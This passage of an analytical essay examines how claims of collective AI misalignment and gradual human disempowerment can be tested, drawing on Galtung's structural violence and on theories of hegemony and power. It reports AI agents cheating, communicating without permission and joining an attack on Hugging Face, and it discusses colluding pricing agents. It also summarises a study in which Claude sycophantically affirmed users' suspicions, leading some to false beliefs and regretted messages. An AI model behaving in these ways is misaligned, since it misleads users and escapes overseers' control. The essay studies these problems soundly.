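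The bigger weakness of this definition is that it does not depend on what people want. De Marzo and colleagues included harmless choices such as tea or coffee among their test questions. If agents that individually lean towards tea settle on coffee as a group, they are misaligned by the deviation definition, though nobody has lost anything. Agents that are each inclined to cheat but stop one another from cheating would be misaligned too. But if each pricing agent in a market would charge too much even when tested alone, the definition does not count the group as misaligned, even though customers overpay, because the group does what its members' dispositions suggest.

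To conclude that deviation is harmful, a researcher must also assume that people want the members' dispositions to prevail. De Marzo and colleagues assume this when they call their agents "individually aligned", but a model's lean towards one of two opinions doesn't show that anyone wants it to lean that way. Without this assumption, their account of how conformity overrides a lean could still be entirely correct, but it wouldn't show that people are failing to get what they want.

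To show that a fault is purely collective, researchers also need members that behave well on their own. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without permission, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. This incident doesn't meet the requirement, because many of the agents were already trying to cheat before they met, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Interaction can make an existing fault worse, but showing this would require comparing such agents with identical ones kept apart.

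### Group agency

Under the group-agency definition, a population is misaligned if the best explanation of its behaviour is that it pursues a goal of its own, and that goal differs from what people want. In a 2011 book, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out when a group counts as an agent. On their view, as summarised in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), an agent needs beliefs that represent how things are, desires or preferences that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. A company can meet these conditions, since it has accounts and forecasts that represent its market, targets that motivate it, and staff who act on both.

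A group's judgments can differ from those of most of its members, which is one reason to take the idea seriously. Suppose three AI systems advise on whether to build a clinic, which makes sense only if the clinic is both needed and affordable. One system thinks it is both, another thinks it is needed but not affordable, and the third thinks it is affordable but not needed. If the group votes on each question separately, it finds by two to one that the clinic is needed and by two to one that it is affordable, so it recommends building even though two of its three members are against it. Counting members' conclusions is therefore not a reliable way to determine a group's position, though this alone doesn't make the group an agent.

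In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that we should believe in a real group agent only if we can't explain the group's behaviour without attributing agency to it. He thinks firms and states meet this standard, even when their members disagree, but not pedestrians on a street, workers on strike, or villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. The strikers bring about a joint effect, but the agents are still the individual workers.

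The diagnosis that a population of AI systems is a group agent with a misaligned goal loses support if the individual systems and their incentives predict the population's behaviour just as well. The two explanations often predict the same thing, so the investigator has to look for a case where they differ. Suppose a regulator suspects that the pricing agents in a market together pursue high profits for the whole industry, and one seller gets the chance to earn more, even in the long run, by undercutting the rest. If each agent is only looking after its own seller, that seller's agent will cut its price. A group agent pursuing industry-wide profits would try to stop it. If the price falls and the other agents merely adjust their prices to suit their own sellers, that counts against the regulator's diagnosis.

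Some philosophers doubt that attributing agency to groups helps predict their behaviour at all, because what a group does depends on how its members manoeuvre against each other. If these philosophers are right, hardly any diagnosis that attributes goals to a population of AI systems will survive. But that would not refute Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment thesis, which doesn't require AI systems to have a goal of their own.

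### One town under four definitions

Suppose a town hands its buses, clinics, building permits and refuse collection to AI systems from several companies. Ten years later the buses run on time, people wait half as long to see a doctor, and taxes are lower. Residents still elect a council, but every council passes the budget the systems recommend. At the last election, candidates who promised to reopen the public library won with a large majority of the vote, but the library stayed closed, as the systems had advised. Earlier disputes ended the same way.

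| Definition | Is the town's AI misaligned? | What would change or settle the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No, if residents mainly want good services | Evidence that residents would have given up some of the improvement to keep their say |
| Influence | Yes | The next council reopens the library against the systems' advice |
| Deviation | Unknown | Tests of whether each system, working alone, would have carried out the residents' choice |
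| Group agency | Probably not | Signs that the systems work together to protect a shared goal, even at the expense of their own tasks |

Punctual buses are not enough to show that the town's outcomes are good, because some residents may want a say for its own sake. If they do, losing it is itself a bad outcome. A survey taken before the town signed any contracts could have measured how much longer residents would wait for a doctor in order to keep their vote effective. Without data from that time, the town's admirers and critics can each attribute to residents whatever preferences support their case.

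The story doesn't show whether the systems deviate. Perhaps the library system would have reopened the building if the budget system hadn't already allocated the money elsewhere. Or perhaps each system would put efficiency ahead of the council's wishes even if it worked alone, in which case the group's behaviour is unsurprising. The story doesn't show group agency either, because the councillors' habit of accepting advice is enough to explain the closed library without supposing that the systems share a goal.

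Two people could agree on every fact about this town and still disagree about whether its AI is misaligned, so more data about buses wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

### Growth that masks lost influence

The town is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", in which prosperity may hide a loss of influence. This is milder than absolute disempowerment, in which people can struggle even to meet their basic needs. Under relative disempowerment, elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and protests and public consultations achieve less. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural effects to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists there have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

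People can gain and lose at once. Suppose their spending falls from 70% of an economy to 7% while the economy grows to twenty times its size. They can then buy twice as much, since 7% of 20 is 1.4 and 70% of 1 is 0.7, so they are probably better off by the outcome definition. But their spending directs only a tenth of the share of production it once did. Whether they have lost influence depends on the decision. They can still get coffee produced, but they may have little control over how much land goes to data centres. Anyone diagnosing misalignment under the influence definition therefore has to specify which decisions they mean.

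The suggestion that prosperity might mask a loss of influence is legitimate only if influence can be measured separately. Otherwise it sounds like an excuse prepared in advance. A painkiller can mask an infection by bringing down the fever, but a doctor who suspects this can order a blood test, and should drop the suspicion if the test is clear. Someone who says that growth is masking a loss of influence likewise needs a separate test, such as checking how decisions turned out when residents and the systems disagreed. If the residents usually got their way, there was no loss of influence for growth to mask.

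*Gradual Disempowerment* mostly respects this distinction. It calls for separate measures of human influence, and it described relative disempowerment in 2025, before anyone could know the outcomes. But its terminology can be confusing. Under the paper's own footnote, an economy is aligned to the extent that it gives people more of what they want, yet the passage on relative disempowerment appears under the heading "Misaligned Economy".

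Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why lost influence would matter even in a prosperous society, and only one of them is a prediction. The first concerns the economy. Even if the quality of life never fell below today's level, they say, people would lose the ability to direct resources towards ends of their own choosing, which would be "an enormous loss of human potential". That is a value judgment, so people can argue about it, but no measurement will refute it. They are more cautious about culture. They call the milder outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself" but warn that people who can't steer their culture will find it harder to stop harmful ideas and habits from spreading. This warning is a prediction that outcomes will tend to get worse after influence is lost. It would be wrong if people lost their influence over culture and harmful ideas spread no further than before, though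 here too someone would have to say how long to wait.

### Changing the definition after the result

Suppose a critic of the town's contracts had warned at the start that AI would make its services worse. Ten years later the services are better, and the critic says the real misalignment was always the residents' loss of influence. This new claim may well be correct, since the library did stay closed. But the critic is wrong to present it as the original claim, which used the outcome definition and turned out to be false.

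This manoeuvre makes the critic's position much harder to refute. The town could have ended up with better or worse services, and its residents could have kept or lost their influence, which makes four possible combinations. The original warning ruled out the two with better services, and a claim that residents would lose influence would have ruled out the two in which they kept it. By accepting either worse services or lost influence as confirmation, the critic rules out only the combination in which services improve and residents keep their influence. This position is still falsifiable, and it would have been fine to announce it at the start, but it is a weaker prediction than either claim alone. If the critic would have moved on to deviation or group agency had the library reopened, even that combination wouldn't have counted against the critic.

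The critic might really have learned from the town that having a say in decisions matters more than a short wait for the doctor. The new diagnosis would then need its own evidence about influence, such as the library vote. The improved services don't show that influence was lost, because services might well have improved in a town that kept control of its AI.

Sceptics can also change the definition after seeing the result. For example, a sceptic might promise that residents will stay in charge, then respond to the library vote by pointing to the punctual buses.

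## Structural violence: measuring harm that has no culprit

Peace researchers have argued since 1969 about whether a society can harm its members when nobody in it means to. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung called such harm structural violence. His critics replied that the term could cover anything he disliked, and sceptics now make a similar objection to collective misalignment. Several researchers then tried to count the deaths from structural violence, and their attempts show which parts of a claim about unintended harm can be tested with data.

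### Galtung's definition

*Violence, peace and peace research* (Galtung, 1969) states that violence is present when people are influenced so that "their actual somatic and mental realizations are below their potential realizations". Somatic realisation mainly means health and length of life, while mental realisation includes things like literacy. The potential level is what a society could achieve with its knowledge and resources. If the actual level is lower, the gap is avoidable, and Galtung calls whatever causes it violence.

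One of his examples is tuberculosis. A death from the disease in 1969, when doctors could treat it, counts as violence, but a death in the eighteenth century doesn't because it may have been unavoidable. Likewise, a life expectancy of thirty wasn't a sign of violence in the Neolithic period but would be one today.

Galtung's definition of violence doesn't require an attacker who means to do harm. He wanted peace to mean the absence of violence, and under the usual, narrower definition a country could be at peace while its poor starved and its granaries were full. He called violence with an attacker personal or direct violence. Structural violence cannot be traced to a particular person, because it comes from unequal power and unequal access to income, schooling or medicine. For example, an earthquake may spare families in concrete houses and kill families in shacks. The earthquake is unavoidable,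 but the difference in housing may not be. Galtung left open whether a case like this makes anyone an "assassin".

His definition therefore depends on consequences and ignores intentions, as Kulveit and colleagues' definition of alignment does.

### The objections

According to *Inequality, Culture, and Violence* (Hillesund and Østby, 2026), Galtung's critics at the time complained that structural violence seemed to cover everything he did not like, and the political scientist R. J. Rummel called it a socialist theory of peace. That label is a little unfair, since Galtung cites both Marxist criticism of capitalist states and liberal criticism of socialist ones, where a small group monopolises power.

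The complaint about breadth is more serious because it concerns testability. If theorists can set the potential level wherever they like, every society will fall short of it, and no observation could show that a society is free of structural violence. To address this, Galtung suggested counting only shortfalls in things that nearly everyone values, so that low literacy counts but a low number of Christians does not. He admitted that this was "by no means satisfactory". His restriction works best for length of life, because hardly anyone wants people to die young.

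The economist Kenneth Boulding, a friendlier critic, accepted the concept in that limited form. In *Perspectives on Violence*, Boulding (1983) wrote that Galtung began "fairly modestly" by counting whatever shortens life as structural violence, and ended by counting almost anything he disliked about its quality. Boulding thought that human genes allow an average life of 70 to 80 years, and that conditions keeping people from reaching it are at least akin to violence.

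Boulding had raised a different objection in "Twelve Friendly Quarrels with Johan Galtung" (1977). As Hillesund and Østby summarise it, he thought "structural violence" was a misleading metaphor because it suggests that poverty is like a thug beating someone up. In his view, poverty and fighting arise through very different processes, so the metaphor distracts people from the structures that do lead to fighting. The choice of metaphor is a matter of wording, but his claim about the processes is empirical, and researchers can test part of it by checking whether inequality and fighting are correlated.

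According to Hillesund and Østby, studies find little evidence that economic inequality between individuals causes civil war. Such inequality is associated with riots, strikes and assassinations, but most of these associations disappear once researchers account for upward mobility. Many studies find that inequality between ethnic or other cultural groups is associated with civil war, but few can establish causation.

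Galtung also predicted that aggression would come mainly from groups that rank low in most respects but high in at least one, such as educated people whom a government shuts out of office, because they have both a grievance and the means to organise. Most of the evidence suggests instead that civil war is most likely among groups that are both poor and excluded from power. Hillesund and Østby still think it is too early to discard the prediction. They suggest, among other things, that some of these groups may rank higher on a dimension that the studies left out, such as education. This suggestion is fair because researchers can test it by collecting data on education.

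The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in his 2008 book *Morality and Political Violence* that Galtung had stretched the word "violence" too far. This objection concerns only wording. If every researcher switched to "avoidable deprivation", the number of early deaths and the evidence about their causes would stay the same. The word may still affect policy, since people who hear of violence tend to look for someone to punish, which doesn't help when no one is responsible.

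Mark Vorobej replied to Coady in *Structural Violence*, arguing that a careful reading of Galtung undercuts each of his criticisms and that the concept is still fruitful for peace research. The 1969 article gives this some support, since Galtung offered "social injustice" as an alternative so as not to overwork the word "violence", and avoided "exploitation" partly because it invites unfounded accusations of intent. But Galtung's careful choice of words doesn't provide a way to measure the harm.

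More recent papers return to the problem of measurement. *As Natural as the Air Around Us* (De Maio and Ansell, 2018) examines the concept's use in health research and finds that it could explain a lot but is defined too vaguely to tell a researcher what to record. *Revisiting structural violence* (Chisari, 2025) reports complaints that the concept blurs unequal power with harm, and that Galtung never explained how violent structures arise. Both complaints bear on testing. If unequal power counts as harm by definition, nobody can discover whether it causes harm. Only a researcher who measured power and health separately could learn from an absolute monarchy where everyone lives to 85. Chisari proposes narrowing the concept by linking it to what the philosopher Michel Foucault called states of domination, arrangements of power in which people lack freedom.

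### Counting deaths

Galtung and Høivik made the first attempt at measurement in *Structural and Direct Violence* (1971), which covered only structural violence that kills. They needed a common unit to compare it with war. They chose years of life lost over the number of deaths because they thought more is lost when a child dies. If both could have lived to 80, a five-year-old who dies loses 75 years and a seventy-year-old loses 10.

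Galtung and Høivik compared the real world with a "potential world" in which a society shares out its existing resources differently. They asked whether life expectancy rises with social position. If the poorest people in a country live as long as the richest, their method detects no structural violence there. The method is therefore narrower than the 1969 definition of violence. A government that wasted its entire health budget might shorten every life equally, which would leave an avoidable gap between actual and potential lifespans but no inequality.

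Köhler and Alcock (1976), in *An Empirical Table of Structural Violence*, used 1965 data on national income and life expectancy to estimate how many fewer people would have died worldwide if every country had reached a standard life expectancy. They drew a curve through the data and took as their standard the life expectancy at the world's average income. Life expectancy rises steeply with income among poor countries and hardly at all among rich ones. For example, TRANSCEND Media Service's *Structural Violence* (2015) notes that raising annual income per person from 100 to 200 dollars extends life far more than raising it from 20,000 to 20,100.

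The calculation approximates yearly deaths as the population divided by life expectancy, because if a population stays the same size and its members live 60 years on average, about one person in 60 dies each year. For example, India in 1979 had 677 million people and a life expectancy of 52, which gives about 13.0 million deaths. The curve for that year gives a life expectancy of 70 at the world's average income, which would have meant about 9.7 million deaths in India. The difference, about 3.3 million, is India's share of the excess deaths.

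The excess across all countries in 1965 was 14 million deaths, about 23% of all deaths in the world that year. Wars killed about 140,000 people that year, so by this measure structural violence killed a hundred times as many. TRANSCEND Media Service calls the 14 million a conservative estimate because Köhler and Alcock had no data on inequality within countries.

Høivik (1977), in *The Demography of Structural Violence*, estimated that structural violence caused 18 million deaths in 1970. He put the world's potential life expectancy at 72 years and the actual figure at 53. The shortfall of 19 years is 26% of the potential, a fraction he called the index of structural violence. He showed that, in a population of constant size and age structure, the same fraction of deaths is due to structural violence. By the approximation above, a population of P has P/53 actual deaths and P/72 potential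 deaths a year, so the avoidable share is 1 − 53/72, or 26%. The world had about 3.7 billion people in 1970, which gives about 70 million deaths, and 26% of these is about 18 million.

That total is sensitive to the potential life expectancy. If Høivik had used 68 years instead of 72, he would have calculated about 15 million.

### How the baseline decides the number

Suppose a country has 100 million people and a life expectancy of 60, so about 1,667,000 people die each year. Three observers disagree about how long people there could live.

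| Attainable life expectancy | Reason for choosing it | Deaths a year at that level | Excess deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | The richest tenth of the country live this long | 1,250,000 | 417,000 |
| 70 | Other countries with the same income achieve it | 1,429,000 | 238,000 |
| 60 | Nobody knows how to do better here | 1,667,000 | 0 |

Observers can agree on every death certificate and still disagree about whether structural violence kills 417,000 people a year or nobody, because they compare the real world with different counterfactual baselines.

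Once each observer has fixed a baseline, events can count against their claims. If life expectancy rises to 70, the second observer must concede that structural violence of this kind has ended, while the first will still count about 179,000 excess deaths a year.

Choosing a baseline is difficult even for something as concrete as length of life. Galtung considered using the age of the oldest person to die in a given year, but rejected it. That age might be too low, because the person missed later advances in hygiene, or too high, because they may have had unusual genes. He proposed the average lifespan of the *p* per cent of people who benefit fully from existing knowledge and resources, but left *p* open. A small *p* could set the baseline too high. The most privileged people may live long partly because healthy people find it easier to become rich, in which case sharing resources equally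 would not bring everyone up to their level.

The size of the shortfall still depends on the standard chosen. *Structural Violence in Texas Counties*, by Winn and Patterson, gives a life expectancy of 78.50 years for Texas and 78.93 for the United States. Japan, Singapore, Spain and a few other countries range from 83.57 to 84.89. Texans fall short by about five months compared with the United States as a whole, and by more than five years compared with any of the other countries.

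A baseline can also move. Suppose life expectancy in a country rises from 60 to 65 while new medicines raise the attainable level from 70 to 80. People live longer, but the gap has grown from 10 years to 15, so by Galtung's definition there is more violence. Galtung accepted this, writing that anyone who makes something newly possible raises the potential level. The result is reasonable if the government keeps the new medicines from the poor, but misleading if the medicines came out last week and nobody has had time to distribute them. A graph of the gap alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

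### Finding the cause

Galtung defines violence as the cause of the difference between the potential and the actual. A researcher who measures this difference can call its cause violence without knowing what the cause is, so the definition makes it easy to mistake the measurement for a discovery of the cause. The cause might be unfair trade, corrupt officials, a lack of doctors or several of these at once, and each would need a different remedy.

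Boulding remarked that people can usually identify the decisions that would wipe out a particular disease, but that the decisions that would end poverty are much harder to identify. He added that even when someone has the power to help and doesn't, it is often difficult to tell malevolence from incompetence.

The estimate of 14 million deaths has the same weakness, because it assumes that a poor country would move up the curve if its income rose. In *Structural Violence at the World Level*, Alcock and Köhler (1979) recall postulating an "economic law of life", by which each 7.7% of extra income per person in poor countries goes with one more year of life. But a correlation across countries doesn't show that higher income lengthens lives, since good schools and honest government could make a country both richer and healthier.

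By 1979 the world total had fallen from 14 million to 11 million, and China accounted for three quarters of the fall because its life expectancy rose from 50 to 64. If the supposed law fully explained those 14 extra years, Chinese income per person would have had to reach about 2.8 times its earlier level (1.077^14). Anyone who credits the improvement to income alone has to show that income grew that much. If it didn't, something else, such as better public health, must have contributed.

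The economist Amartya Sen offers a better model of how to look for causes. As Winn and Patterson describe it, he compared the number of women in a population with the number expected if women and men had equal access to food and medical care. In the Indian states of Punjab and Haryana he found 0.86 women for every man, which suggests that many women had died early. To look for the cause, he compared regions. The Indian state of Kerala had 1.03 women per man, so a culture common to all of India couldn't be the explanation. Poverty alone couldn't explain the shortage either, because some poorer regions and countries didn't have one. Sen looked instead at women's position within the family, including whether they earned money outside the home and owned property. The regional comparison ruled out two popular explanations that the national total could not have, though it doesn't prove that Sen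 was right.

### A baseline for human influence

A claim that people have lost influence to AI has the same structure as Galtung's. Whoever makes it has to say how much influence people have now, how much they would otherwise have had, and what produced the difference. When Kulveit and colleagues warn of a loss of human potential, they need to say what people could have achieved and under what conditions.

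The present level is harder to measure here than it was for Galtung and his successors, because influence has no unit as natural as a year of life. Galtung himself noted that power is difficult to measure, except in the formal sense of voting rights. But a rough measure is enough to show why the baseline matters. Suppose a town has run its services with AI for ten years, and its residents' objections now change 30% of disputed decisions, down from 40% before it adopted AI. In similar towns that never adopted AI, the figure fell from 40% to 25% over the same period.

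The town's residents have ten percentage points less influence than they used to, but, judging by the other towns, five more than they would probably have had without AI. A critic who points to the loss and a supporter who points to the relative gain can both be right. They contradict each other only if one of them adds that AI caused the loss, and judging by these figures it probably didn't. Some other change, such as a national law that took powers away from towns, seems to have reduced residents' influence everywhere, and AI may even have softened the effect. That conclusion could be wrong, because towns that chose AI may have had more stubborn residents to begin with.

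A comparison with towns that never used AI also can't settle whether AI towns could do better. The critic may want a baseline in which the same town uses the same AI but lets the council overrule it easily. This standard is legitimate and the closest to Galtung's potential world, but it is also the easiest to inflate, since nobody has observed the better arrangement and the critic can imagine it as generously as he or she likes. The critic can limit this by using an arrangement that exists somewhere. If a neighbouring town gives its council an easy override and residents there change 45% of disputed decisions, then 45% is a defensible standard. It would be evidence against the critic's claim if other towns copied the arrangement and their residents gained no influence.

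AI also makes the moving baseline a bigger problem. If AI keeps raising what a society could achieve, the gap between that potential and what the society actually achieves can widen for decades, even while people's lives improve and their say in decisions stays the same. Someone who used only the size of that gap as evidence of misalignment could report that misalignment was getting worse every year. To make the claim testable, they would have to publish the actual and potential levels separately.

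## Hegemony: when consent is read as a sign of domination

Galtung's successors could count early deaths without asking anyone how they felt. Theorists of hegemony think a dominated group can be content. They therefore distrust the evidence that seems natural to use when checking whether people have lost influence, which is what people say when asked and whether they complain.

The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci developed the idea in a Fascist prison, where he tried to explain why workers in western Europe had not overthrown capitalism. He argued that the ruling class governs largely by consent, because schools, churches and newspapers spread its view of the world and workers come to accept much of it. He called this kind of rule hegemony.

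In *Power*, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2005) describes two ways of reading Gramsci. In the first, consent is a state of mind, and workers have absorbed ideas that serve their employers. In the second, which the political scientist Adam Przeworski favours, consent is a bargain that workers keep for as long as they can improve their living standards under capitalism. The second reading, unlike the first, is fairly easy to test, because consent should collapse if living standards fall far enough, though someone has to specify how far.

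Lukes distinguishes three dimensions of power. A factory owner who wants to keep polluting a town uses the first if he wins a council vote on smoke, and the second if he keeps smoke off the council's agenda. He uses the third if he shapes what the residents believe and want, so that they accept the smoke as natural and no conflict appears. Lukes thinks that power is "at its most effective when least observable".

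### Counting both protest and quiet

If miners in a town owned by one company strike, a believer in hegemony can say that they are rebelling against domination. If they never strike, the believer can say that the domination goes too deep for them to notice. The miners have to do one or the other, so nothing they do could count against the claim that they are dominated.

But a strike and the absence of one can't both support the same claim. If the miners are more likely to strike when the company dominates them than when they are freely content, then a strike supports the claim of domination and a decade without strikes counts against it.

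The believer might reply that strikes are even rarer under deep domination than under contentment. That could be true, but then a strike is evidence against deep domination. Someone who means both ordinary and deep domination is making two claims, and each needs its own prediction.

### The pluralist objection

In the 1950s and 1960s, American political scientists known as pluralists argued that no single elite ran American cities. In 1958 Robert Dahl proposed that researchers test for such an elite by identifying its supposed members, collecting important decisions on which their wishes conflicted with other people's, and checking whether they regularly got their way. When Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, he found that different people prevailed on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations.

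Nelson Polsby, another pluralist, attacked the idea that an analyst can assign "real" interests to a class. If workers disagree with the analyst about what is good for them, the analyst can attribute the disagreement to false consciousness, meaning that the workers misunderstand their own interests. Then what workers say and do matters only when it fits the theory. Polsby also asked how anyone could study a protest that didn't happen. Every event has endless alternatives, and an outsider who chooses which of them matter is likely to choose those that suit the theory.

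Raymond Wolfinger added that if a theory predicts that people would rebel if they were free, and they don't rebel, either power stopped them or the theory is wrong about what free people do. We can't tell which from the lack of rebellion alone, which is the Duhem-Quine problem again. The objection is strong even if hidden power exists, because a researcher who may assign people's interests, choose which missing events count and explain away disagreement has no way to discover a mistake.

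But the pluralists' own method could miss some exercises of power. Dahl concluded that almost any dissatisfied group could find a spokesman in New Haven politics, but Lukes points out that he studied only groups that had succeeded. A city where one firm kept every inconvenient issue from coming up could look just as open. Lukes is also right that power may have been exercised even where this is hard to prove, but that possibility isn't a reason to believe that it was.

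### What people would otherwise have done

Lukes accepts that anyone who alleges hidden power must provide some evidence. The claim that A exercised power over B implies that B would otherwise have thought or acted differently. This counterfactual is easy to support in an open dispute, because B has said what B wants. If B is silent, the researcher needs some other reason to think B would have acted differently, and must also identify the mechanism by which A prevented it.

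His main example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air, but East Chicago passed a pollution law in 1949 and Gary did not pass one until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, whereas Gary depended on US Steel, which had built the city. US Steel hardly had to intervene. Campaigners recalled that its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up. He then analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had such a reputation.

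This partly answers Polsby. The city next door had actually passed the law, so Crenson didn't pick a missing event that only an outsider cared about. He would also have been wrong if cities with powerful firms had acted as early as the rest. But his evidence supports the second dimension of power better than the third. Gary's residents may have wanted clean air all along and kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs, in which case nobody had changed what the residents wanted. Lukes himself places the study on the border between the two dimensions.

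### When control weakens

Gramsci suggested that a better way to test whether people believe what they profess is to watch them when control over them lapses. When the French Revolution cut the Church off from its followers, for example, the Church lost a great many of them. Lukes adds the example of India's Untouchables. Large numbers of them converted at various times to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which offered hope of escaping caste discrimination, although outsiders sometimes thought they accepted the caste system.

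John Gaventa applied this kind of test to an Appalachian mining valley in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980). The miners had put up with great inequality for long periods, and Gaventa looked at what they did when the power over them weakened. If they had been quiet because they were content, a weaker opponent should have made little difference. If power had kept them quiet, they should have begun to protest. He concluded that power had helped keep them quiet, partly by shaping what they thought. His study is evidence against the pluralist assumption that people without visible grievances agree with how things are. It is weaker evidence that power shaped the miners' beliefs rather than just frightening them, because frightened people also speak up when the danger passes.

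James Scott thinks subordinate people stay quiet mostly out of fear and prudence. His 1990 book collects evidence of what people under slavery, serfdom, caste and colonial rule said when their masters weren't listening. He found mockery and hopes of revenge in jokes and songs, and in slave quarters, taverns and secret religious meetings. Scott distinguishes a thick theory of hegemony, on which people believe in the values that justify their low position, from a thin one, on which they merely think that position is inevitable. The hidden dissent is evidence against the thick theory. Scott rejects the thin one because slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often and almost always lost, so if they misjudged their chances, they were too hopeful rather than too resigned.

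Lukes replies that Scott drew most of his evidence from openly brutal societies, where people had every reason to pretend. Scott's argument may not apply where power is gentler and harder to see. In applying his rule of interpretation, Scott also tends to read obedience as disguised resistance even when he has no record of what people said in private. Someone who always read obedience this way would have a theory as hard to refute as the one Scott attacks. Scott does concede that Gaventa's study supports both the thick and the thin theory.

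In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner disputed the broader claim that shared belief in ruling ideas holds whole societies together. They argued from historical evidence that the lower classes had not absorbed those ideas under feudalism, early capitalism or late capitalism. If peasants never believed what their lords believed, the belief can't explain why they obeyed. This argument doesn't rule out narrower claims about particular groups and beliefs. By 2005 Lukes was making only narrower claims, and he wrote that the third dimension of power is never more than partly effective outside fiction.

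The various explanations of quiet therefore make different predictions.

| Why people stay quiet | What they say in private | What they do when control weakens |
|---|---|---|
| They freely agree | The same as in public | Carry on as before |
| They are afraid | Complaints | Protest soon |
| They see no alternative | Complaints, but few demands | Protest once they learn of an alternative |
| They have absorbed their rulers' values | The same as in public | Carry on, at least at first |

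Researchers can tell agreement from fear or resignation by looking at what people say in private and how they act when control weakens. It is harder to tell whether people agree freely or because they have absorbed the values of those who dominate them, which is the case that most interests hegemony theorists.

### Deciding what people really want

A researcher who calls absorbed values a sign of domination needs some standard of what is good for the people who hold them. Lukes proposed in 1974 that people's real interests are what they would choose if they were free of the power in question. The critic Ted Benton objected that such conditions may never exist, and that the observer decides which imaginary conditions count. Colin Hay found it condescending for an academic to claim to see interests that ordinary people miss.

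In 2005 Lukes stopped defining power as acting against someone's interests, since powerful people can also advance the interests of others, and he admitted that everyone has many interests that conflict. He now said there is no final list of real interests. Which ones count depends on what the researcher is trying to explain, and the researcher has to justify the choice. He kept the term "false consciousness" but used it for the effects of a power to mislead, from which nobody is immune. The revised claim is easier to test if the researcher names the interest first, but it is also easier to adjust afterwards, because the researcher can always choose a different purpose and with it a different interest.

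A case Lukes takes from Amartya Sen shows how much an independent standard helps. In 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, a survey asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, although women were considerably worse off in health and nutrition. Doctors can examine people's health, so researchers can find the widows' reports misleading without claiming to know better than the widows what is worth wanting.

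The survey doesn't show why the widows complained so little. They may have come to think of hardship as normal for women, as Sen suggests, or they may have complained only among themselves, as Scott would expect. The philosopher Jon Elster adds that people sometimes stop wanting what they can't have without anyone making them, like the fox who decided that the grapes were sour. Lukes answers that power can shape wishes even if nobody intends it, but someone would still have to find the mechanism by which it does so.

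### Contentment with AI advice

A woman asks an AI assistant whether to leave her husband, follows its advice, and says a year later that she is glad she did. The assistant may have helped her see what she already wanted, or it may have led her to want what it recommended. She would probably be content either way, so her contentment is weak evidence for either explanation.

People's contentment with an outcome is also weak evidence that they influenced it, as with the voters whose taxes were about to fall anyway. *Power and luck* (2012) summarises the argument of the philosopher Brian Barry, who would call such people lucky rather than powerful.

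Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of captured judgement in real conversations with Claude. Two of the four work at Anthropic, which sells Claude. The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them until economic need seems more important than wildlife, or write a public comment that misstates their view.

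Sharma and colleagues distinguish potential from actualised disempowerment. A doctor could disempower a patient, because the doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, but a good doctor doesn't. Similarly, a user who asks Claude for moral verdicts gives it an opportunity to replace the user's values with its own. The study counted disempowerment as actualised only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as regret over a message Claude had written or an action based on a false belief.

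The main sample contains 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level, which is a lenient standard when there are only four levels.

| What is distorted | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
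|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Conversations with only moderate potential could also show actual distortion, so the last column isn't a subset of the middle one. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up some 40% of all use. The announcement of the study, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, describes AI's influence in personal matters as helpful in the vast majority of cases. But if there were 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

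Claude rarely made things up in the worrying conversations about reality. More often it agreed too eagerly with what users already suspected, and they built on its agreement. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them and ended relationships as a result, mostly without signs of regret. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

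Sharma and colleagues measured the rise in moderate or severe disempowerment potential in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. The rise was sharpest around June 2025. It also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. New Claude models released around June may have contributed, but the rise took months. Signs of actual disempowerment also rose that summer, then fell by the end of the period.

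Users gave higher approval to conversations with disempowering potential, but not to all the actualised cases. Users who had adopted false beliefs were still more satisfied than average, while approval was well below average where actions or value judgements showed signs of actual distortion. (The rated conversations, unlike the December sample, included some distorted value judgements.) The low approval is hardly surprising, since conversations were often placed in this group because the user expressed regret. The high approval for false beliefs is more informative, because it shows that users can be pleased with an assistant that has misled them.

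Developers might be training assistants to mislead by rewarding answers that people like. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that stands in for human approval during training, on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. So this kind of training may not create the problem, but developers can't rely on it as a fix.

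### Whether the markers are independent of contentment

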